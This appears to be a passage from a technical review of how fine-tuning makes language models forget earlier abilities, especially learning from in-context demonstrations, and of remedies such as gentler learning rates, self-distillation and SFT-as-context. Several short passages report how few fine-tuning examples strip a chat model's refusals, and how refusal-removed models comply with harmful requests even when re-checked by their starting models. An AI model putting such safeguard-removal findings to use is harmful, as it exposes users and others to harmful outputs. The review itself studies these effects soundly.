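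| Model | Starting model | After classification tasks | After generation tasks | After mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.2 / 46.6 | 37.7 / 27.0 | 38.9 / 37.1 | 38.8 / 33.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 41.2 / 52.9 | 43.5 / 48.0 | 36.0 / 40.8 | 45.8 / 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.7 / 56.3 | 45.5 / 47.7 | 40.0 / 40.1 | 40.5 / 43.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.9 / 54.0 | 40.1 / 48.1 | 35.7 / 41.3 | 39.6 / 45.7 |

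In all twelve cases, the few-shot score fell and the gain from demonstrations shrank. HellaSwag, for example, asks a model to choose the likeliest of four endings to a passage. After classification tuning, Llama-2-7B scored 47.4% on it zero-shot but only 24.2% with five demonstrations, about the same as guessing. The model could evidently still choose endings, but the demonstrations made it less accurate.

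To find where a model represents the task, the researchers gave it demonstrations with shuffled labels, which usually lead to wrong answers. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's average output on correct demonstrations. For each task, they picked the ten heads whose replacement most increased the probability of the right answer. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the task's function vector.

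Adding the starting model's function vector for HellaSwag to a tuned model raised its score by 7.3 points on average in one set of tests. Subtracting the vector of the newly trained task also helped, in one case raising the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The researchers tried the addition at five different layers and reported the best result, so the recovery would probably be a little smaller in use.

They also trained with two penalties that keep function vectors stable. After training on the classification tasks this way, Llama-2-7B averaged 53.2 with demonstrations on a slightly larger set of tests, compared with 27.7 after ordinary LoRA tuning and 54.4 before any tuning. It learned the new tasks about as well as it did with ordinary LoRA tuning.

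Jiang and colleagues conclude that new tasks overshadow old ones without overwriting them. But a model can keep every skill it had and still become worse at few-shot prompting, because working out the task from demonstrations is a large part of in-context learning.

### How quickly old performance returns

Another way to test whether an ability survives fine-tuning is to retrain the model briefly. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's underlying capabilities and rarely altered the capabilities themselves. A few steps of training on a relevant task revived the old behaviour.

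Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call such losses spurious forgetting. They trained a new model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 other people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

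For the recovery test, they took copies of the model from throughout this training, trained each one for a single pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final one. A copy that had lost the facts behind the unseen questions would still have got them wrong, so the facts had survived even though the model had stopped producing them when asked. The retraining was not especially brief, though, since half of the old set would be 300,000 questions at six per person.

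Much less fine-tuning was enough for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Ten examples that taught it to be completely obedient cut the share of harmful requests it resisted from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99%. Refusing is a simple behaviour, so a model that had never learned it might do so almost as fast. Neither experiment measured learning from demonstrations.

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) set thresholds for "suppressed" and "lost" before running the tests. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 579 of the model's own maths solutions, about eight times each. The model then solved 95.4% of held-out problems, but only 59.3% after twenty harsh updates on everyday instructions. A comparison model trained on many more solutions, once each, kept its accuracy.

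Two recovery tests led to opposite conclusions. In the first, Sheikh added the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped early or gave no boxed answer. This recovered 41% of the loss relative to the comparison model, and only 6.5% after a different round of training on bare answers. By the test's threshold, the skill counted as lost. In the second, five updates on 160 examples with new problems after the instruction training recovered 98%, well above the 75% threshold for suppression. Twenty updates on chat responses with almost no mathematics worked just as well, so the retraining had not simply retaught the maths. This recovery is less surprising because the training used LoRA, which kept the original weights frozen, and the model had already solved 94.7% of the problems with those weights alone.

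In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a similar test on instructions in the prompt. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. The models became steadily worse at this. In most failures, they also couldn't tell which of two answers matched the requested view, so they weren't simply refusing to express it.

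In Llama-3.1, both abilities had fallen to near zero. Briefly training the model to recognise views raised both above 90%, and the model largely kept its trained preference when the prompt didn't specify a view. The retraining included no instructions to adopt a view, but the recognition prompts were worded much like the steering prompts, which may have helped.

### Suppression first, lasting loss later

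In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed fine-tuning for much longer. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions but could still understand them well enough to predict what came next after a passage containing them. This understanding faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

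The suppression of in-context learning and the fading of internal representations seem to have different causes, because they depend differently on the learning rate. If successive steps of the Adam optimiser push a weight the same way, t steps at learning rate η move it by about ηt, so the time to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If the steps go back and forth at random, they partly cancel and move the weight only about η√t, so the time is proportional to 1/η². Across three learning rates, the time to suppression scaled as 1/η and the time for the representations to fade scaled as 1/η². Luo and colleagues therefore attribute the suppression to steady pressure from the training data and the lasting loss of representations to accumulated random noise.

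The researchers saw the same order of events in a 34-million-parameter model trained on mixed English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after step 100. It recovered French immediately if retraining on both languages began before the deterioration, but relearned it much less readily if retraining began later. Since 100 steps is a short run, ordinary fine-tuning could go past the point of easy recovery, at least in a very small model. In code models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers found a similar gap between the change in output and the deterioration of representations only in some cases.

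Palit and colleagues found both suppression and erasure in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. They taught it new facts and tracked its recall of old ones it had previously answered correctly. Recall of the old facts collapsed early in training. The researchers then subtracted the strongest single component from the change that training had made to each weight matrix, expecting this component to contain whatever the new facts had in common. This restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. Even with the edit, recall of the old facts declined slowly, which the researchers attribute to gradual erosion of individual facts. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts.

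### What would count as erasure

An ability is erased if no prompt recovers it and relearning it takes as long as learning it did the first time. Neither condition is enough alone. A failed prompt doesn't prove that the ability is gone. In Luo and colleagues' artificial language, the tuned models still understood the missing expansions but did not produce any, even when the prompts were full of them.

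Using relearning speed to test whether an ability survived requires a comparison with a model that never had it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) makes this comparison in speech models that were trained on one language and then switched to another. Models that had once learned German relearned it faster than models that had started with English. The advantage was smallest when the researchers removed the earliest layers, which suggests that those layers held most of what remained.

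Slow relearning can also wrongly suggest that an ability was erased. When Luo and colleagues retrained their models on the full language, the suppressed models relearned the higher-level patterns much faster than an untrained model learned them. But they relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than the untrained model, because they first had to undo the suppression. This comparison comes from a single run. After much longer fine-tuning, the advantage remained only at the highest level.

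The choice of retraining data can also affect whether a loss looks permanent. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes models that researchers had trained to forget certain material. Retraining on a tenth of that material was enough to restore performance. The same kind of loss looked permanent when researchers used one forgetting method and retrained on unrelated data.

Repairs that use the starting model's weights are weaker evidence that an ability survived fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, split the change in each weight matrix into components, kept the strongest and discarded the rest as noise. Without retraining, this recovered an average of 81% of the loss on damaged benchmarks and kept 73% of the gains on improved ones. But it also moves the weights partway back to their starting values, so it may restore a lost ability instead of uncovering one that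 survived. The same objection applies to Palit and colleagues' edit, although the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it knew the new facts equally well.

A fair test of in-context learning itself would be to retrain the tuned model briefly on demonstrations of some tasks, then use arbitrary labels to measure whether it learns from demonstrations of other tasks. Giving the same retraining to a model that had never learned from demonstrations would show how much of the improvement was newly learned rather than recovered.

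Recovering lost performance shows only that the recovered part survived. Function vectors restored some of the lost performance in Jiang and colleagues' models, but the rest could have been suppressed or erased. The difference matters much less to users than to developers. Someone writing an ordinary few-shot prompt is unlikely to know that a translated version would work better, and many users cannot retrain the model. Sheikh writes that for anyone who fine-tunes such a model and stops there, the ability is "gone in practice".

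## How learning rate and training method affect the loss

Developers who run the fine-tuning themselves can try to prevent a loss instead of repairing it afterwards. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about how. Several groups argued that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes forgetting because it is off-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it did not write. They recommended training a model on its own outputs. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) replied that ordinary SFT causes little forgetting if the developer picks a low learning rate and a small batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update of the weights. Both sides measured general abilities such as following instructions, not the gain from demonstrations.

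### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. They tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or tool use, which requires calling the right software with the right inputs. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and drew a curve through the best combinations of new-task score and average score on six older tests. As the models got better at the new task, their older scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply after maths training.

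Their explanation starts from the fact that a question usually has many acceptable answers, and RL favours the ones the model already tends to give. To measure how far one set of answer probabilities, q, lies from another, p, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Let p describe the starting model and S the set of correct answers. Then for any q that is always right,

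KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_S) − log p(S).

Here p(S) is the starting model's probability of answering correctly, and p_S is p with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up to add to 1. Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p_S. So the closest model that never errs gives correct answers in the same proportions as the starting model.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A half the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Removing the wrong answer leaves A at 62.5% and B at 37.5%, a divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.22, from the original model. Training on an SFT dataset that contains only B gives a divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.20, although this model is also always right. RL with a right-or-wrong reward repeatedly moves the model towards its own correct answers. The proof that it ends at the always-correct model closest to the original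 assumes conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

The researchers tested the link between divergence and forgetting by measuring how much of its ability to recognise clothes a small network lost as it learned to tell even digits from odd ones. The divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, or 93% when calculated in the direction used in the example above. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

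SFT did best in the small network, forgetting less than RL, when the researchers chose labels that kept the divergence as low as possible. On this account, off-policy training causes forgetting only because other people's answers tend to differ greatly from what the model would have written.

### Answers from the current model

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 instruction models with one to eight billion parameters on IFEval-style instructions, MMLU questions or an arithmetic game called Countdown. For SFT, they used answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For RL, they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and rewards the better ones.

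After SFT on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tests. After GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost none. When trained on instructions, the model gained more from SFT than from GRPO (25.2 points against 18.4) but also lost more on the other tests (27.8 points against 3.4).

Training a model on its own answers did little to prevent forgetting if the answers were out of date. When the researchers collected correct answers from the starting model only once, the models still forgot a great deal. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the models forgot little or nothing and did about as well on the new task as after ordinary SFT. GRPO also worked about as well without its usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, except for Llama models trained on instructions, so the penalty was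 not the main protection against forgetting.

Their data fit the KL explanation only loosely, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across models, methods and tasks. A one-billion-parameter Llama trained on its own earlier MMLU answers diverged less than one trained on the 70B model's answers (39.3 against 48.4), but its scores on other tests fell more (34.6 points against 28.9).

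In a test of SFT on the starting model's answers, Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001. The model forgot less but scored lower on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. They concluded that SFT involves a tradeoff between performing well on the new task and limiting forgetting.

### A model as its own teacher

RL needs a way to score answers, and many datasets offer only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model's in-context learning to get round this. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), gives one model two roles. The student sees only the question x. The teacher sees the question and a worked answer c from the dataset, with a request to answer in its own way. Training then goes as follows:

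1. The student writes an answer ŷ.
2. At each token of that answer, the teacher, with c in view, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss for one answer is

Σₜ KL( p_teacher(· | x, c, ŷ₍<t₎) ‖ p_student(· | x, ŷ₍<t₎) ),

where ŷ₍<t₎ is the part of the answer written so far. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves too.

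The teacher has to be good at the task and stay close to the starting model. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples on its own and all of them with the matching worked answer in its prompt. With the worked answer, its divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. The next table shows percentage scores after training on one task at a time.

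| New task | Starting model | SFT | SDFT | Older tests after SFT | Older tests after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The starting model averaged 65.5% on the older tests, so SDFT preserved almost all of its performance on them. SFT lowered some scores much more than others, which the average doesn't show. After chemistry training with SFT, IFEval fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, while MMLU fell only from 71.7% to 64.6%.

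Training on a fixed set of answers from the same teacher worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT, so SDFT's gain in new-task accuracy did not come from the teacher alone. SDFT also depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven points with 14 billion. SDFT took about four times as long to train as SFT, and students sometimes picked up phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...".

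For each method, Shenfeld and colleagues tried several learning rates and batch sizes and reported the model with the best validation score on the new task. They did not consider retention when choosing the model.

### The same data with gentler settings

Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment on the same model and compared two SFT runs. The last column of the table shows their joint score, explained below, calculated from the table's other figures.

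| Model | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Six older tests | IFEval | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 | 0 |
| SFT, harsh | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 | 15.40 |
| SFT, gentle | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 | 23.65 |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 | 69.11 | 25.53 |

The gentle run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, which is one question out of 97, and kept 9.27 points more on the older tests. A developer who picks the model with the best tool-use score would choose the harsh run and give up nearly 30 points on IFEval for one more correct answer. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried the gentle settings, so their rule for choosing a model could have led them to pass over a much better SFT result.

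Joshi and colleagues also reran Chen and colleagues' experiments. Each cell below shows the gain on the new task, followed by the average change on five other tests, both in points.

| Model and new task | SFT, harsh | SFT, gentle | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
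| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

With the 8B model on MMLU, gentle SFT learned more than harsh SFT and forgot nothing. In the other cases, GRPO still had some advantage in either learning or retention. The off-policy data could therefore explain a loss of a few points, but not the losses of 20 or 30 points that made SFT look so bad.

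The learning rate used in *Retaining by Doing* is uncertain. The paper gives 0.000005 for its larger models, but Joshi and colleagues took 0.00005 from the released training script. SFT probably used the higher rate, because Joshi and colleagues' harsh runs, which used that rate, lost nearly as much as the paper reported. An instruction run at the lower rate, with a smaller batch, lost only 1.6 points.

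Chen and colleagues used batches of 64 or 128, which may explain why they found that the model learned too little at a low learning rate. In the 8B MMLU rerun, cutting the batch size from 128 examples to 16 gave eight times as many updates over the same two passes, while the learning rate was a fifth as high. The smaller-batch run could therefore move the weights as far in a consistent direction as the larger-batch run, but in smaller steps. Joshi and colleagues do not explain why smaller steps protect old abilities. In their runs, how far the weights moved did not distinguish the models that forgot from those that did not. *RL's Razor* likewise found, in a small-network experiment, that weight changes predicted forgetting poorly.

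That paper's results are also the hardest to explain with Joshi and colleagues' argument. Its SFT runs included a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, and its curves used the runs with the best trade-offs, not just those with the best new-task scores. SFT still caused more forgetting than RL. The model was smaller, at three billion parameters, and Joshi and colleagues did not rerun those experiments.

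### Scoring gain and retention together

To choose settings fairly, Joshi and colleagues add up two changes from the starting model:

joint score = (change on the new task) + (average change on older tests).

If a model gains 30 points on the new task and loses 4 on the older tests, its joint score is 26. They calculated this score for every combination of seven learning rates and three batch sizes. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three new tasks and older tests in nine categories, which now included maths and safety. For SDFT, they also tried two speeds for the teacher's moving average. They chose settings on separate validation questions, except for tool use, where the test was too small to split.

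| New task | Method | Gain | Loss on older tests | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Law | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| Law | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 |

The methods perform almost equally well on chemistry and tool use. A theoretical paper, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), also finds little difference between them in learning a single task.

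On law, SDFT gained more than SFT and lost about half as much on other tasks. The difference was larger when that loss was limited to 3 points, where SFT could gain only 7.3 points on law and SDFT could gain 18.5. On-policy training such as SDFT may therefore be worth the extra compute when a new task is hard to learn without hurting performance on others.

SDFT also caused forgetting when Joshi and colleagues tuned it badly. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests with free-form answers fell by roughly 20 to 49 points across the three tasks and both methods. Choosing the SDFT law model by its law score alone gained 0.1 points on law but lost another 3.1 on the older tests. Choosing the SFT chemistry model by its chemistry score alone gained 2.2 points and lost 7.1. But SDFT avoided severe losses over a wider range of learning rates than SFT, and beyond that range it usually lost less.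 *iSDFT* (2026) suggests that SDFT can still cause forgetting because the standard method treats the teacher as the complete target, not just as a direction to move in. The paper calls this a "maximum-plasticity choice".

The joint score gives the new task as much weight as all the older ones together, so a large loss on one of the older tasks may lower the score only slightly. After law training, both methods lost about 23 points on IFEval, which takes only 2.6 points off the joint score. A developer who needs one particular ability should check it separately.

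Testing every setting on every older ability takes a lot of compute, but Joshi and colleagues found it mostly unnecessary. Three tests (MMLU, maths problems and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine categories. For SFT, a search that lowered the learning rate whenever the loss exceeded 2 points needed four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use and came within 2.7 points of the best joint score for law.

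### Learning one task after another

Training on several tasks in turn gives a model more chances to forget. In the original SDFT experiment, a model trained with SDFT on three tasks in sequence kept each earlier skill, while a model trained with SFT began to lose each skill as soon as training on the next task started.

Joshi and colleagues repeated this with chemistry followed by tool use, without the medical data, which was unavailable. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 32 in both stages, the model trained with SFT reached 64.26% on tool use but lost most of what it had learned about chemistry. They then lowered the learning rate to 0.00001 and the batch size to 16 for the tool-use stage only. The model learned tool use and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as with SDFT. In another run, a model trained with SFT learned chemistry, tool use and law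 in turn without a severe loss.

The harsh run lost its chemistry performance early in the second stage, so stopping sooner would not have prevented the loss. A third pass through the data at a low learning rate raised the chemistry score slightly, but not to the best result from two passes at a higher rate.

### When a lower learning rate does worse

A low learning rate can also leave a model worse off than a high one. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on 20,480 maths problems with long worked reasoning. Before training, it scored 64.2% on IFEval. After one pass at their usual learning rate, it was much better at maths, but its IFEval score had fallen and its gains on programming and science questions were limited. With a smaller learning rate, the training carried over even less well to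 other tests.

Longer training reversed the loss. After eight passes through the data at the usual learning rate, the model scored 68.9% on IFEval, higher than at the start, and had also improved at programming and science questions. Ren and colleagues call this pattern "dip and recovery". The model's answers first became very long and often followed unproductive lines of reasoning, then grew shorter and more accurate.

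This can be reconciled with the results of Joshi and colleagues. If a model has to get worse before it learns the new way of reasoning, a low learning rate prolongs that stage, so the score after one pass reflects an early point in learning rather than the eventual effect of a low rate. In the tool-use experiment, by contrast, the low-rate run reached almost the same score as the high-rate run, so it had nearly finished learning. The starting models also differed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already followed instructions well and had little to gain on IFEval from further training, whereas a pretrained model could still improve.

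Two learning rates are therefore best compared when both models have learned the new task about equally well, rather than after the same number of passes over the data. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by training one model at several rates until each run recovers.

Performance does not always recover. With the same data, a 1.7-billion-parameter model showed little or no improvement even late in training. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate for the 14B model, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, performance dropped again on most tests, including maths. Even the successful runs made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

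### What LoRA saves and costs

LoRA restricts the weight changes to small added matrices, so one might expect it to limit forgetting too. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning by training Llama-2 models on programming and mathematics. With the small matrices that most people use, the LoRA models learned substantially less than the fully fine-tuned ones but kept more of their performance in other areas.

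Later results suggest that LoRA doesn't always learn less or forget less than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that it learns as well on small and medium-sized datasets, and Liu and Niehues found no clear reduction in forgetting when they tuned translation models with it. LoRA may have forgotten less in earlier experiments partly because it learned less, as happens when the learning rate is too low. Joshi and colleagues ran all their comparisons without LoRA and leave open whether their results would hold with it.

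There is more direct evidence that LoRA does not reliably protect few-shot performance. Jiang et al. and Lee et al. both used LoRA in experiments where few-shot scores fell.

LoRA works best at a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines, so rates for the two methods are not comparable. Yang and colleagues used a rate of 0.002 on Llama-2. That would be extreme for full fine-tuning but less so for LoRA, which trains only added matrices and is probably what they used.

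### How many demonstrations the tests used

The retention tests in this dispute were nearly all zero-shot. Ren and colleagues used no demonstrations, and the prompts that Chen and colleagues print contain none. Joshi and colleagues tested zero-shot when they repeated the SDFT experiments. They do not say how many demonstrations they used in their larger set of tests, but the starting model has identical scores on the tests that appear in both sets, so the larger set was almost certainly zero-shot too.

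Neither *RL's Razor* nor the SDFT paper gives the number of demonstrations in its test prompts. The SDFT paper's scores for the starting model on four multiple-choice tests are within 0.2 points of the zero-shot scores that Joshi and colleagues report, which suggests that the SDFT prompts also had no demonstrations.

A model can do well on zero-shot tests and still have become much worse at few-shot prompting. After classification training, Jiang and colleagues' Llama-2-7B lost over four times as many points with demonstrations as without, so a zero-shot test would have missed most of the loss. A zero-shot test can also overstate the loss, since a model that answers in the wrong format may recover when demonstrations show it the right one. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the loss was on tests with free-form answers, where format matters most.

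SDFT offers some indirect evidence that in-context learning can survive fine-tuning, because its teacher has to use a worked answer in its prompt. The method still worked when a model learned a second or third task, even though the teacher had already been fine-tuned by then. But the worked answer is for the same question the teacher has to answer. Learning a new task from examples with different inputs is much harder, and a model could lose that ability while still making good use of a worked answer.

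He and Hu's early run at a higher learning rate comes closest to testing how the rate affects in-context learning, but it also used different training data, so it can't isolate the rate's effect. Repeating their swapped-label test on the harsh and gentle models from the tool-use experiment would give a clearer answer.

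## Public maths and coding models compared with their starting models

People who download a tuned model can't change the learning rate its developers used, but they can usually download the model it started from as well. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 such pairs. The tuned models were far better at their own subject and much worse at following instructions. The researchers recovered most of both abilities by having the starting model read the tuned model's answer before writing the final one.

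### What the specialists gained and lost

Sixteen of the specialists, eight for maths and eight for code, are popular models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They were all fine-tuned from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on long step-by-step reasoning. Tang and colleagues trained the other three from Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models to estimate the nutritional content of meals.

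The table gives average scores in per cent, except for the nutrition error. The last column shows the results of the remedy described below.

| Test | Starting model | Tuned model | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths models** | | | |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| MathIF, correct answer | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
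| MathIF, all format rules followed | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| **Coding models** | | | |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 77.0 | 65.9 | 78.8 |
| **Nutrition models** | | | |
| Average error on English meals (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Reply in the language of the meal description | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
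| Recognising text that isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

The tuned models lost an average of 33.2 points across all 11 general measures, including some not shown here. Much of this loss comes from the nutrition models, whose two general scores each fell by about 76 points. The other nine measures fell by an average of 23.7 points.

The nutrition models also provide the clearest example of what went wrong. Under their prompt, the model must give the carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy in a meal or, if the input is unrelated to food, point that out and set all four numbers to zero. When the researchers entered "Hello, world!" as the meal, the starting model identified it as not food, but the tuned model gave it a carbohydrate value.

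The training data consisted of 40,000 meal descriptions in English, so the model could ignore the instructions about other inputs and languages without penalty. This resembles the format specialisation seen in mT5. A low learning rate did not prevent it. The researchers used 0.00001, as in Joshi and colleagues' gentle runs, but with larger batches and ten passes through the data.

### Letting the starting model write the final answer

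The remedy, SFT-as-context, requires no further training:

1. The tuned model answers the question.
2. A program removes any reasoning and puts the answer into a new prompt, along with the original question and some fixed instructions.
3. The starting model reads this prompt and writes the final answer.

For maths and coding, the starting model is instructed to return the specialist's answer unchanged unless it finds a definite error or a broken requirement. If the specialist never finishes, repeats itself endlessly or writes too much to fit, the starting model answers alone. This happened with 3.7% of MathIF answers.

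To measure how well this works, Tang and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the two models it closes:

R = 100 × (combined score − worse model's score) / (better model's score − worse model's score).

On AIME, R is 100 × (53.8 − 11.3) / (56.0 − 11.3), or about 95%. On average, the method kept 92.0% of what the specialists had gained and recovered 94.2% of what they had lost.

In one MathIF problem, the model must find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1 and write its whole response in lower case. The starting model used lower case but made an arithmetic mistake and answered −8x + 3. The specialist correctly answered −13x + 3 but used capital letters. The starting model then copied the specialist's solution in lower case, which met both requirements.

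Choosing between the two models' answers would not have solved this problem, because each answer was wrong in one respect. Tang and colleagues compared their method, SFT-as-context, with an ideal selector that always picks the better of the two answers. On MathIF, 30.7% of SFT-as-context's answers were both correct and in the required format, compared with 27.2% of the selector's.

*CPR for LLMs* (2026) switches between the starting model and the specialist within an answer. A small trained router uses the specialist only for tokens the starting model would get wrong. In four combinations of model and subject, this method outperformed the specialist on the specialist's own task and fully recovered the general abilities.

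Tang and colleagues tested a simpler method on nutrition, averaging the two models' token probabilities, but did not test this router there. With the Gemma model, averaging produced replies in the right language only 11% of the time, compared with 96% for SFT-as-context. The tuned model was so likely to write the English word "contributes" after a food's name that averaging could not suppress it.

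### What the second pass costs and where it fails

In maths and coding, the second answer is short. On AIME, the specialist wrote an average of 13,814 tokens and the starting model added 698. Across all the maths and coding tests, the second pass increased the tokens generated by at most 13%. The nutrition specialists wrote much shorter answers, and the second pass roughly tripled the total for English meals.

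These figures measure the extra computation for someone who would have used the specialist anyway. For an ordinary question, the specialist's first pass is wasted. On the reading test SQuAD2.0, the coding specialists generated about 10,800 tokens per question before the starting model answered in about eight. The user also has to run two models instead of one.

The largest remaining loss was in following MathIF's format rules, mainly because the 7-billion-parameter starting model often returned only the final number in a box, even when the question required a certain word or highlighted sections. The combined score was 7.5 points below the starting model's for 7-billion-parameter models and 1.8 points below for 32-billion-parameter models. Repeating the question at the end of the prompt helped considerably. Without this, the share of answers that followed all the rules fell from 45.8% to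 36.1%.

A more serious failure occurs when the first answer is harmful. Tang and colleagues tested seven models that other developers had altered, without fine-tuning, to remove their refusals. The starting models complied with 17.4% of harmful requests on average, and the altered ones with 71.1%. When the starting models read the altered models' answers first, they complied with 62.3%. The prompt includes an instruction to trust the first answer and doesn't mention safety, so different instructions might work better.

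### What the starting model learns from the answer

These results suggest that a specialist's skill doesn't have to be in the same weights as the general abilities, because the starting model can pick up much of it from the prompt. Whether this counts as in-context learning, and to what extent, depends on the task. On AIME, for example, the starting model can succeed just by copying a number.

Copying can't explain some of the results. On English meals, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average error of 17.44, and the tuned Qwen3-4B had 16.46. When Gemini read Qwen's estimates, its error fell to 14.08, so it must have improved on some of them. With non-food inputs, the starting models had to reject the specialist's answer, and they nearly always did. A second pass by itself didn't help the starting models, whose error on English meals rose slightly, from 35.3 to 36.6, when they read their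 own first answers.

Tang and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation, in which the model first infers what domain a question belongs to and then answers accordingly. Let p*(y) be the ideal probability of answer y. Suppose that, after reading the specialist's answer, the starting model assigns the right domain a probability of at least 1 − ε. If it gives ideal answers whenever it has identified the domain, then its overall probability for any answer is at least (1 − ε) · p*(y), so

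KL(p* ‖ p_combined) ≤ −log(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.05, the divergence from the ideal is at most about 0.05. But the proof assumes that the starting model already has the skill and only needs to recognise when to use it. This is plausible for choosing the language of a reply, but much less so for competition maths, where the starting models solved only 11.3% of the problems even though they presumably recognised them as maths.

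Reading an answer to the same question, as the teacher does in self-distillation, is also easier than learning a task from other examples. The model that reads the answer is the starting model, so its success doesn't show whether the specialist can still learn from a prompt. In one control, the tuned nutrition models read their own first answers with the same instructions and still recognised only 17.9% of the non-food inputs.

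### Which training methods transfer from maths

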